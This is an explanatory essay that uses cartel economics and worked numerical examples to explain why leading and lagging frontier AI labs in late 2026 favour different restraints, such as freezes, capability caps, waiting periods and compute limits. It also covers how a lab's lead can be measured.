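# Why leading and lagging AI labs want different kinds of restraint

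## Why unequal labs disagree about slowing down

Proposals to slow down artificial intelligence (AI) are rules, agreements or promises under which the companies at the front of the field would build new systems more slowly, stop at some level, or demonstrate certain safeguards before continuing. The heads of the largest companies called for something of this kind in the autumn of 2026, but they did not all mean the same thing, partly because some companies were ahead of others. A rule that barely affects one company may take away an advantage that its rival spent years building, so two companies can share a worry and still reject each other's remedy.

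Suppose that one company's best model is six months ahead of its nearest rival's, and that the heads of both companies sincerely think AI is moving too fast to be kept safe. The head of the leading company offers to stop work tomorrow if the other stops too. She refuses, because her company would have the weaker product throughout the pause and would still be six months behind when it ended. She proposes instead that both accept a ceiling slightly above the best model that exists today. He refuses, because his company would reach the ceiling within weeks and then have to wait there while hers caught up. Although both are sincere about the danger, each has some reason to suspect the other of using it to gain a competitive advantage.

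The leader is the company in front, and the laggard is the one behind. Which company is which depends on what a given restraint limits. For example, a company with the best model but too few chips is the leader under a limit on model capability and the laggard under a limit on computing power. The capability gap is the distance between two companies' best models, and it is most convenient to measure in months of progress.

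A frontier lab trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability that anyone has reached. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts the four biggest as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Meta and Microsoft also train large models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which matter even where an American agreement does not bind them. Berkowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead. Some American labs lead and others lag, but as a group they are ahead of the Chinese labs.

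### Four kinds of restraint

In a *freeze*, every lab stops where it is, so a lab whose capabilities are six months ahead when the freeze begins is still six months ahead when it ends. The technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood among the labs that August to a yellow flag in Formula One, when the drivers slow down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. A freeze would also keep the leader in first place, but it would preserve the size of the lead, which a driver loses when the cars bunch up behind the safety car.

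A *cap* is a ceiling on capability or computing power that is the same for every lab. If the ceiling is 100 points on an agreed test, a lab at 95 can gain 5 more points and a lab at 70 can gain 30. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed a cap on capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They would measure progress towards the limit mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The ceiling would rise as confidence in safety techniques grew and as people became more capable.

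A *speed limit* is a rule on how fast labs may advance, such as a ban on using a new model to help build the next one until 60 days have passed. Amodei wants the law to contain a very similar rule. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him proposing a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen. The wait slows a lab because AI now does part of the work of AI research, and the lab has to use its previous model for that work until the wait ends. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, even on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

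A *safety floor* is a minimum set of tests, audits or safeguards that every covered lab must meet. For example, a floor might bar labs from releasing a model until an outside auditor has checked whether it helps people make biological weapons. A floor mostly imposes a cost rather than directly limiting capability or speed, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, objects to that cost. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's big firms get the rules that suit them, because large labs can absorb fixed costs that small developers cannot. The usual answer is to exempt small developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. That addresses the complaint about start-ups, but a smaller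 frontier lab would still pay the same compliance costs as the leader. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries instead that a lab could game a compulsory risk report without much difficulty.

Real proposals combine these kinds of restraint. According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers a capability limit to a cap on computing power. The limit would block any model past a certain capability threshold unless its developer had made matching progress on safety. This is in effect a cap that lifts for any developer that meets a safety floor, and Altman and Brockman propose something similar for each successive threshold. A leading lab may well welcome the floor but dislike the cap, so the two parts have to be judged separately.

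### Two conditions, and two identical firms

Economists have long studied cartels, which are groups of competing firms that agree to compete less, usually by keeping prices up or output down, so that all of them earn more. Most governments outlaw cartels, so a member that feels cheated cannot go to court, and the agreement lasts only if each member finds it worth keeping. Labs that promise each other to go slowly, without a law to enforce the promise, are in much the same position. As Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, any lab could slow down alone tomorrow, but the proposals from industry depend on the others slowing down too.

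Such an agreement has to meet two conditions. Under the participation condition, a firm joins only if it expects to do at least as well inside the agreement as without one. Under the incentive condition, a firm keeps its word only if it would gain less by cheating now than it would lose afterwards. An agreement can meet either condition for a firm without meeting the other. Many firms would sign and then cheat, because a cartel member does best when it cheats and the others comply. A laggard that expects to overtake everybody might refuse to sign a deal that it would have honoured.

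The simplest case has two identical firms that sell the same product at the same cost. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, starts from this case. If the firms compete, each undercuts the other until the price falls to cost and neither makes a profit. If both hold the price up, they earn, say, 100 between them in every period, or 50 each. Both would rather take part than compete, because competing would leave them with no profit.

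Now suppose one firm cuts its price very slightly. It wins all the customers and earns the whole 100 for one period. The other firm notices and stops trusting it, the price drops to cost, and both earn zero from then on. A firm thinking of cheating is therefore choosing between earning 100 once and earning 50 every period.

Which is worth more depends on how much the firm cares about later money, and the discount factor measures exactly that. It is the value today of one unit of profit next period, a number between 0 and 1 that economists write as δ. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 counts next period's 50 as 45, the 50 after that as 40.5, and so on down. A higher number means a more patient firm. To add up the whole stream, call its value V. The firm gets 50 now, and next period it faces the same endless stream again, worth δ times V today. So V = 50 + δV, which gives V = 50 / (1 − δ).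 The firm keeps its word if

50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100, that is, if δ ≥ 0.5.

Cheating on the cartel is worth 100. Keeping to the agreement is worth 125 at a discount factor of 0.6, so the cartel holds, but only about 83 at 0.4, so the cartel collapses.

If a firm can borrow and lend at a rate R per period, its discount factor is 1 / (1 + R), so a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to interest of 100 per cent per period. Hardly any firm is that impatient from one month to the next. A period in this example is the time the other firm needs to notice the cheating and react, which can be long. But at 10 per cent interest a year, cheating would have to go undetected for a little over seven years to pay. By that arithmetic, two identical firms that can watch each other's prices should collude quite easily.

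Collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. Each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by undercutting the others. With n identical firms, the threshold for how patient they must be becomes 1 − 1/n, or about 0.67 for three firms and 0.75 for four. Differences in cost make collusion harder still. Ivaldi and colleagues also warn that the sharp line between full collusion and none is specific to this very simple example. In more complex cases, there is a middle range in which more patient firms can sustain somewhat higher prices.

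### What carries over to AI labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that compete for a prize while their speed adds to a risk for the whole industry. In that model, a voluntary pledge to keep a common pace fails the incentive condition, because each lab would gain by speeding up again from the agreed pace. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies separate participation and deterrence bounds to a hypothetical pause between the United States and China. In its worked example, a voluntary pause can hold for at most 18.9 months, because computing power keeps growing while both sides wait, which shortens the time a secret project would need to reach the frozen frontier.

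Detecting cheating matters at least as much for labs as it does for firms setting prices, and it is probably harder, because rivals can't see a training run the way they can see a shop's prices. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs hold to comparable standards. In the example, secrecy lengthens the period and so lowers the discount factor. This is one reason Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access to a lab, before he asks for any limit on speed. He calls them the key step for verifying promises about pace.

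The two-firm example also assumes that there is always another period. Some people in AI doubt this because they think a lab whose models can improve themselves might gain a permanent lead. A lab that believes this should multiply its discount factor by the chance that the contest is still open next period. With an ordinary yearly discount factor of 0.9 and an even chance that somebody wins outright within the year, the product is 0.45, so the cartel that looked safe at 0.9 is now below its threshold.

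A pause among AI labs has a different purpose from a price cartel. A price cartel harms customers to raise its members' profits, and a member that cheats bears none of the harm. Labs that restrain themselves for the reasons they give would do so to reduce a danger to everyone, including themselves, so a lab that breaks a pause adds to a danger it also faces. If that danger is equivalent to a loss of 20 for the lab in the period when it breaks away, cheating brings 80 instead of 100, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.375. However, a lab counts only its own share of the harm, which may be small compared with everyone else's.

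Punishment also works differently for labs than for price cartels. Ivaldi and colleagues note that a threat deters cheating only if the others would want to carry it out once someone had cheated. Cartel members can make such a threat credibly because it only requires going back to ordinary competition. For labs, the punishment is a return to the race they were afraid of in the first place. A lab that thinks racing could end in catastrophe may prefer to let a cheat go unpunished, and the cheat may guess this. Even so, in the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the threat of racing later can be enough to make both firms go slowly now.

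Antitrust law was designed with price cartels in mind, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might prevent a coordinated pause. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Suspicion of such agreements is reasonable, because an agreement among rivals to hold back can protect a market position while also protecting the public. A pause also means that customers get newer products later, and if medicine is among the uses, as Amodei hopes, the delay could harm patients.

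### Three claims to test

The story of the two company heads rests on claims that seem obvious but could be wrong. One is that laggards like freezes less than leaders do, because a freeze would keep them behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* builds a similar pattern into the strategy it studies, in which the firm behind always races while the firm ahead may pause and wait for it. A laggard that campaigned for a freeze would be evidence against the claim, as would a leader that fought one without some other reason, such as a rival outside the agreement.

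Another claim is that leaders resist caps that would erase their lead. The evidence for this is hard to interpret, because a leader can publicly support a cap while arguing for a ceiling so high that it never binds, or for a measure on which it trails its rivals.

The last claim is that different beliefs about the risk can be enough to make labs want different restraints. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland, whose group is not a frontier lab and has no lead to protect, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. He also has more faith than Amodei in caps on the computing power used for AI research. They differ because they disagree about time, with Lifland thinking that it will take many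 years of slowdown to get the risk very low. The claim is hard to test because belief and interest often lead to the same position. The head of a leading lab could easily sign the same proposal whether he thinks the danger is manageable or only wants to stay in front.

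## Measuring who is ahead, and by how much

It is hard to tell whether a lab's position on a restraint suits its interests without knowing whether the lab is ahead. The right measure depends on what the restraint would limit, whether that is model capability, computing power, release dates, or spending. An analyst can then rank the labs on that quantity alone and, if possible, express the gaps between them in months of progress. The choice of measure matters because in late November 2026 the order of the labs changed a good deal from one measure to the next.

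### The standings in late November 2026

A cap on general capability needs a general measure of capability. Researchers often use the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for first place on the index. First place does not mean that a model can do a person's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

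Anthropic led a rival index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65, above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But thezvi notes that Fable leads only at its maximum setting, and that the top models tie at 62 one setting lower.

Arena is a website where people vote on models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. IT之家's weekly summary of the votes, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), puts Google models in the top three places for 23 to 29 November and no OpenAI model in the top ten. In the same week, Anthropic held the top three places for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. IT之家 warns that the votes measure what people like rather than what models can do, so they would be a poor basis for a cap.

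Which lab is ahead also depends on what the tests cover. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it led Epoch's index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Its lead came partly from a record maths score, as Lee explains in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. AI research is mostly software work, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* So anyone who wanted to slow the use of AI in AI research would have had to treat Anthropic as the leader that month, although OpenAI was first overall.

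Under a limit on releases, who is ahead depends on release dates. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If a 60-day ban on new releases had begun on 15 November, Anthropic and Google would have entered it with models less than a week old, while OpenAI would have had to keep selling its previous one. That could be expensive for OpenAI, because customers switch quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports data from Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many models. Use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of its launch and has a half-life of about six weeks.

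A cap on computing power requires counting AI chips or measuring the electricity that reaches their data centres. The widest gap in computing power is between countries. ChinaTalk estimates that the top US labs have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. National electricity output would be the wrong measure. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that spare power can't train a model without advanced chips.

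Comparing labs by money gives a different result again. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The American labs are harder to rank against each other because, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out, Google's AI spending is included in the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet. A limit on spending would first have to make the labs report it in the same way.

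### From points to months

Someone drafting a rule about time needs a lead in index points converted into weeks or months. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, OpenAI's overall lead of two points in September equaled about seven weeks of progress.

Leads that small are close to the limit of what the index can detect. Epoch gives an uncertainty range around each score. For o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, the range runs from 145.3 to 148.5, a span of nearly three months of progress. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, ProPakistani reported a score of 161 against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference that may have been noise. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer statistical method that gives better-justified ranges and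 allows a direct comparison of two models, which a rule that names a leader needs.

A more direct way to count months is to look up when the leader passed the laggard's current score, though the answer can differ from converting points to months at the average rate. When GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in early September, a lab whose best model scored 161 was five points behind, which converts to a little over four months. But Fable 5 had reached 161 in June, only about three months earlier.

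The same thing happens with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. At the long-run average of 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the frontier rose faster than that average during 2026. Where dates are available, they are a better guide than converting points to months, because the conversion assumes a steady pace.

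Changing the tests can also change the measured gap. When Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index on 27 October, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60 per cent of the new version, and developers cannot easily train on those, deliberately or by accident. But Artificial Analysis also dropped some tests and replaced others, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from using private tests.

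Amodei estimates that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story about his essay of 30 November. He gave these figures to explain why a six-week delay at Anthropic was "substantial", and small gaps make such a delay look more generous.

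Independent figures are close to his, at least for China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Chinese lab DeepSeek claimed a smaller gap of three to six months for the model it released in April, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the American advantage in computing power should by itself put US labs about 13 months ahead. A Chinese lab is therefore much further behind under a cap on computing power than under a cap on capability.

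### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch's count, the top place changed hands 17 times by early summer 2026, after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

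These figures count models, but restraints apply to labs, and the lead passes between labs more slowly than the median of seven weeks suggests. A lab keeps its lead when its new model replaces its old one at the top. On Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 is followed directly by its o3-pro. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first at the end of October and another Anthropic model was first a month later. A lab can also go a long time without leading. Before Fable 5, Anthropic had not led Epoch's index since 2024, although the top place changed many times in between.

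Epoch finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, so the lead has not passed between countries in that period.

### What labs keep inside

All these figures describe models that outsiders can use and test. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. During that time, a lab can use the model for its own research or give a few partners access, but the model doesn't appear in public rankings.

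Public scores made Anthropic look like a laggard in April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which AI Central reports was three points ahead of the best public models from Anthropic and Google on Artificial Analysis's index. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and given it only to about forty vetted partners. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. If he is right, Anthropic was ahead that April, and anyone who ranked the labs by public scores would have misread its motives for any restraint it proposed.

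He may be right, but outsiders have little to go on. Tech Trenches, a blog that is sceptical of Anthropic, complains that the company is the only source for the dates of its more recent training delay, and the same is true of Mythos. Some indirect evidence suggests that Mythos was a strong model, at least in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find such flaws before the public could. This does not show how Mythos compared with whatever OpenAI had not yet released.

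The size of the error depends on how long each lab waits between finishing a model and releasing it. If both labs progress steadily at the same pace, then

true gap = public gap + leader's wait − laggard's wait.

The public gap is correct if both labs wait equally long before releasing their models. ChinaTalk argues that American labs wait longer than Chinese labs, citing evidence that Chinese labs rush their models out. It adds two months to Epoch's average gap of seven, which makes the American lead about nine months. Between two American labs, the correction could reverse the order. Suppose lab A is publicly one month ahead and waits one month before each release, while lab B waits four. The true gap is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, so lab B is two months ahead.

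Delayed releases also distort the count of changes in the lead. A lab that finishes the best model in February and releases it in June seems to overtake its rival in June, although it has been ahead for four months. The median of seven weeks therefore describes the public ranking, and the true order may change more or less often.

The difference matters most for a speed limit on AI research, since the models that speed up research are the ones a lab's own staff use. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI calling GPT-6.2 Astra its "first externally released model" to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. The phrase leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier. A lab that wanted to break an agreement could hide its progress in unreleased models.

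The surest way to measure a lab's lead is to give outside evaluators access to the labs' internal information. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that the rate at which Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in a year. That estimate compares Anthropic only with its own past, and METR would need similar access to two labs to judge which is ahead.

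### What turnover does to a lab's demands

A lab has the most reason to insist on terms that favour the leader when it expects to be the leader once they apply. Suppose a rule will take effect in a year, and will then be worth 10 to the lab in front and −10 to the lab behind. A lab that is certain to be in front values the rule at 10 and will fight for it. A lab with a 60 per cent chance of being in front values it at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and would probably trade it away for a small concession. Its rival, with a 40 per cent chance, expects to lose only 2, so it has little reason to leave the negotiations over the rule. If the odds are even, the rule is worth nothing to either lab on average, and they can accept or reject it for other reasons.

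The few labs that trade places at the top may well have nearly even odds of leading at a later date. If the best public model changes about every seven weeks, it will change about seven times in a year, and a lab's managers could predict little about its place next autumn from its place today. If this uncertainty softens labs' demands, they should find it easier to agree on rules that start later, or that apply year after year while they change places, than on rules that start at once.

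When the lead changes hands often, an immediate freeze is more attractive to the leader, because the freeze would secure a lead that might otherwise last only a few weeks. It is less attractive to a laggard that expects to be in front soon. But a lab that thinks the next lead could become permanent will care a great deal about who holds it, however often the lead has changed hands before.

The argument also depends on the laggard having a real chance of leading. Chinese labs have not led Epoch's index since 2023, and with about a sixteenth of the computing power, they have little reason to expect to lead soon. The American side's steady lead has not made it relaxed about slowing down, either. On a trip to Washington, Qian spoke with people who wanted a bigger lead over China before slowing down. None of them had a clear answer when Qian asked how big a lead would be enough.

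## What each kind of restraint does to a lead

A lab deciding whether to accept a restraint will want to know how the rule would change the gap, and how much that change would harm it. A small worked example, with illustrative numbers not drawn from real labs, shows how much the answer varies between kinds of restraint.

Two labs sell AI models to the same customers. Capability is counted in months of progress, and the leader is 6 months ahead. The leader's share of the revenue that the two labs earn between them is

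share = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × gap)),

where e is about 2.718. With no gap, each lab gets half. Each extra month of lead multiplies the leader's odds, meaning its revenue divided by the laggard's, by e^0.2, or about 1.22. A lead of 6 months gives odds of about 3.3 to 1, which is a share of 77 per cent.

While both labs race, the leader makes one month of progress each month. The laggard makes 1.25 months of progress because it can copy the leader's work, hire its staff and read its publications. The gap therefore shrinks by a quarter of a month each month and closes after 24 months. Each lab judges a rule by its own average share of revenue over those 24 months.

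### Four rules worked through

Under a freeze, the gap stays at 6 months. The leader takes 77 per cent of the revenue throughout and the laggard 23 per cent.

If both labs go at half speed, the leader gains half a month of progress each month and the laggard gains 0.625. The gap closes by an eighth of a month each month, so it is still 3 months at the end. The leader's share slides from 77 to 65 per cent. When the gap moves steadily from a months to b months, the average share is

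[ln(1 + e^(0.2a)) − ln(1 + e^(0.2b))] / [0.2 × (a − b)].

With a = 6 and b = 3, this gives the leader 71 per cent and the laggard 29. In a race the gap falls to zero, so b = 0. The sum is then (1.463 − 0.693) / 1.2, and the shares are 64 and 36 per cent.

The last rule is a cap set 3 months above the leader's present level. The leader reaches the cap after 3 months and has to stop, with its lead at 5.25 months. The laggard starts 9 months below the cap and makes 1.25 months of progress each month, so it reaches the cap after 7.2 months. The labs are level for the remaining 16.8 months. The leader averages 75.5 per cent over the first 3 months, 62.6 per cent over the next 4.2 and 50 per cent after that. Over the whole period, the leader averages 55 per cent and the laggard 45.

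So the leader ranks the rules, from best to worst, as freeze, half speed, race, cap. The laggard's ranking is the reverse, because the shares always add up to 100 and one lab's gain is the other's loss. If revenue share were all that mattered, no restraint could please both labs. An agreement needs something else that both value, such as money saved on development or a lower risk of disaster. To accept a freeze instead of racing, this laggard would want a benefit worth at least 13 per cent of the two labs' combined revenue.

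A shorter freeze hurts the laggard less. If both labs stop for 6 months and then race for 18, the shares are 70 and 30, so the laggard loses about 6 points compared with racing throughout.

### When the leader is pulling away

Now suppose the laggard gains only 0.75 months of progress a month and the other assumptions stay the same. In a race, the gap then widens by a quarter of a month each month and reaches 12 months at the end.

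| Rule | Shares if the laggard is catching up (leader/laggard) | Shares if the leader is pulling away (leader/laggard) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 77/23 | 77/23 |
| Both at half speed | 71/29 | 82/18 |
| Race | 64/36 | 85/15 |
| Cap 3 months above the leader | 55/45 | 59/41 |

Racing now gives the laggard only 15 per cent, so it prefers the freeze, which gives it 23 per cent. The leader prefers to race. Laggards therefore dislike freezes only if they expect to catch up. If a laggard campaigned for a freeze, it might be because it expected to fall further behind.

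A laggard could have good reasons to expect that, because AI models now help build their successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* links the near-doubling in speed that METR found at Anthropic to this kind of help. A rival with weaker internal models would probably get less of it.

The gap in capability between two labs can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a lab takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it covers the second half of that distance in about 3 months. By the paper's equations, a rival that follows the same path exactly 6 months later trails by about 6 per cent of the distance when the leader starts and about 70 per cent when the leader finishes. If customers care more about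 what a model can do than about when a rival will match it, the leader's market share would grow throughout.

Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power limits Chinese labs' ability to keep up, and that these labs have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls. Anthropic competes with them, so it has an interest in the controls. But if Anthropic is right, closing the loopholes would give Chinese labs more reason to want a freeze, because they could no longer count on catching up.

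### How far to trust the rankings

The 0.2 in the formula is a guess about how strongly customers prefer the better model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides a commercial prize between labs with a formula of the same form, but uses 0.075 a month. At that value, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds by only 2.5, compared with 11 in the example. The leader's share becomes 61 per cent under the freeze, 58 at half speed, 56 in a race and 52 under the cap. The order is the same, but the gap between the best and worst rules for the leader shrinks from more than 20 points to 9. The 0.075 doesn't come from customer data either. The paper sets it at the value that makes racing labs spend half of their computing power on research.

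The laggard's preference depends on the length of the period. The laggard only draws level at the end of the 24 months, so it never leads in the example. If the race lasts 48 months at the same speeds, the laggard leads by 6 months at the end. Both labs then average 50 per cent from racing, while the cap gives the laggard 47 per cent. Over periods longer than about 43 months, this laggard would rather race than accept the cap, because the cap would keep it from overtaking.

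Whether a laggard prefers a cap depends on why it is faster. If it has more chips or better researchers, it can pull ahead after catching up. If it is faster only because it copies, it will have nobody left to copy once it catches up, so it will prefer the cap however far ahead it looks. A laggard that fights a cap may well believe that it can win outright.

Copying also complicates speed limits. The half-speed rule in the example slows the laggard's copying along with everything else, but a real rule might not. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower 6 months behind gets about four fifths of its initial progress from what the leader has already worked out. Copying closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, so it weakens as the labs get closer. If the laggard's 1.25 months of monthly progress is split the same way, 0.25 comes from its own research and 1 from copying.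 The gap in a race still starts to close at a quarter of a month each month, but it levels off at around 4.5 months, and the leader averages 73 per cent. If the rule halves both labs' own research but leaves copying alone, the gap shrinks towards 2.25 months and the leader averages only 65 per cent. The leader therefore prefers racing to this rule, although it preferred half speed in the original example.

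The limit could also be a ceiling on progress itself, for instance half a month of progress per month for every lab. The laggard then can't go faster than the leader, however much it copies, so the gap stays at 6 months and the leader gets the same 77 per cent as under a freeze. People could describe all three rules as "both labs at half speed".

### High ceilings and ceilings that lift

A higher cap hurts the leader less. In the example with the laggard catching up, a cap at the leader's present level gives the leader 53 per cent, and a cap 12 months above that level gives it 61. A cap 24 months above never binds during the period, so the leader gets 64 per cent, the same as from racing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar as a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. The bill would affect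 today's lead only once labs got near whatever level the law defined.

A ceiling may also lift for a lab that improves its safety, as in the Amodei proposal that the Associated Press reported. Suppose the ceiling is again 3 months above the leader, and each lab needs 2 months at the ceiling to satisfy the regulator. The leader loses 2 months of progress. The laggard also waits 2 months when it arrives, but it was moving faster, so it loses 2.5 months of progress. Once both are through, the gap is half a month wider than it would have been in a race, whereas a fixed ceiling would have erased it.

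The result changes if the labs need different amounts of time. If the laggard can reuse safety methods that the leader developed and published, it might satisfy the regulator in 2 weeks, and the leader would have paid for research that both labs use. If the leader's larger safety staff can satisfy the regulator in 2 weeks while the laggard needs 6 months, the lead grows a great deal.

### Slowing down alone

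Everything so far assumes that the rule binds both labs, but a lab can also hold back by itself. Anthropic did this in November, when it put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model.

If the leader in the example stops for six weeks and the laggard does not, the laggard gains almost 2 months on it and overtakes it after 18 months, and the leader's average share over two years falls from 64 to 57 per cent. If both labs stop for the same six weeks, the leader's share rises by nearly 2 points, to 66 per cent. It is therefore consistent for a leader to offer to stop if its rivals do and refuse to stop alone. Anthropic's own loss from stopping alone would surely be different, since nobody credits it with a steady six-month lead over OpenAI.

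*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives little reason to expect that one lab's restraint will lead its rivals to slow down. In its baseline, with three labs, a small act of restraint by one does not change what the others do.

*Agreements Have a Clock* compares several restraints on a leading country whose rival keeps racing. It measures the lead as the time the rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped, which is 12 months at the start. When both countries race, the lead never falls below 9.9 months. It falls to 3.9 months if the leader's researchers may use only older models, and to 1.5 under a monthly ceiling on risk. A 12-month pause eliminates it. If the leader must spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the low point is still 9.9 months, because in that scenario the chips come from serving customers and not from research. The rules differ in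 strictness, so this ranking is rough, but a safety requirement that the leader can meet without cutting research shortens its lead no more than racing does.

### Limits on computing power

A fixed ceiling on the number of chips and a limit on the percentage that labs may use for research have very different effects.

In both of Gan's papers (*Agreements Have a Clock* and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*), research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a lab with four times its rival's chips moves twice as fast if everything else is equal. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making labs use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. If both labs previously spent 50 per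 cent on such research and now spend 5 per cent, each slows to about a third of its old speed. The larger lab still moves twice as fast as the smaller one, so the percentage limit preserves its relative advantage but makes its lead grow more slowly.

A fixed ceiling set at the smaller lab's number of chips removes the difference in speed. The gap between the labs stays the same, except for what the laggard can copy, whereas a cap on capability would bring them level. A lab with the best model but few chips might welcome such a ceiling because it would stop a richer rival from overtaking it by buying more chips. The advantage would go to whichever lab gets the most out of each chip.

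The AI Futures Project's simplest version of a freeze requires labs to use all their computing power to serve outside customers and to leave idle whatever they can't sell. That suits a lab with plenty of customers, but a laggard with as many chips and only 23 per cent of the revenue might have to cut its prices or switch machines off. Letting labs rent spare chips to others would ease this problem.

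Chips also affect how fast labs progress after a freeze. The AI Futures Project expects labs to prepare for a pause by generating training data beforehand, and warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could make progress very fast once the deal dissolves. In Gan's calibration, chips keep accumulating and a lab's research capacity doubles every year, so after a one-year freeze, progress that used to take 6 months would take only about 3. The leader keeps its lead in capability through the freeze, but the laggard then needs less time to cover that gap. The lab that bought more chips during the freeze gains most.

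### Waiting periods

Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one, according to The Straits Times, compared with the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law. The AI Futures Project suggests using only models that finished training perhaps 9 months earlier for AI research.

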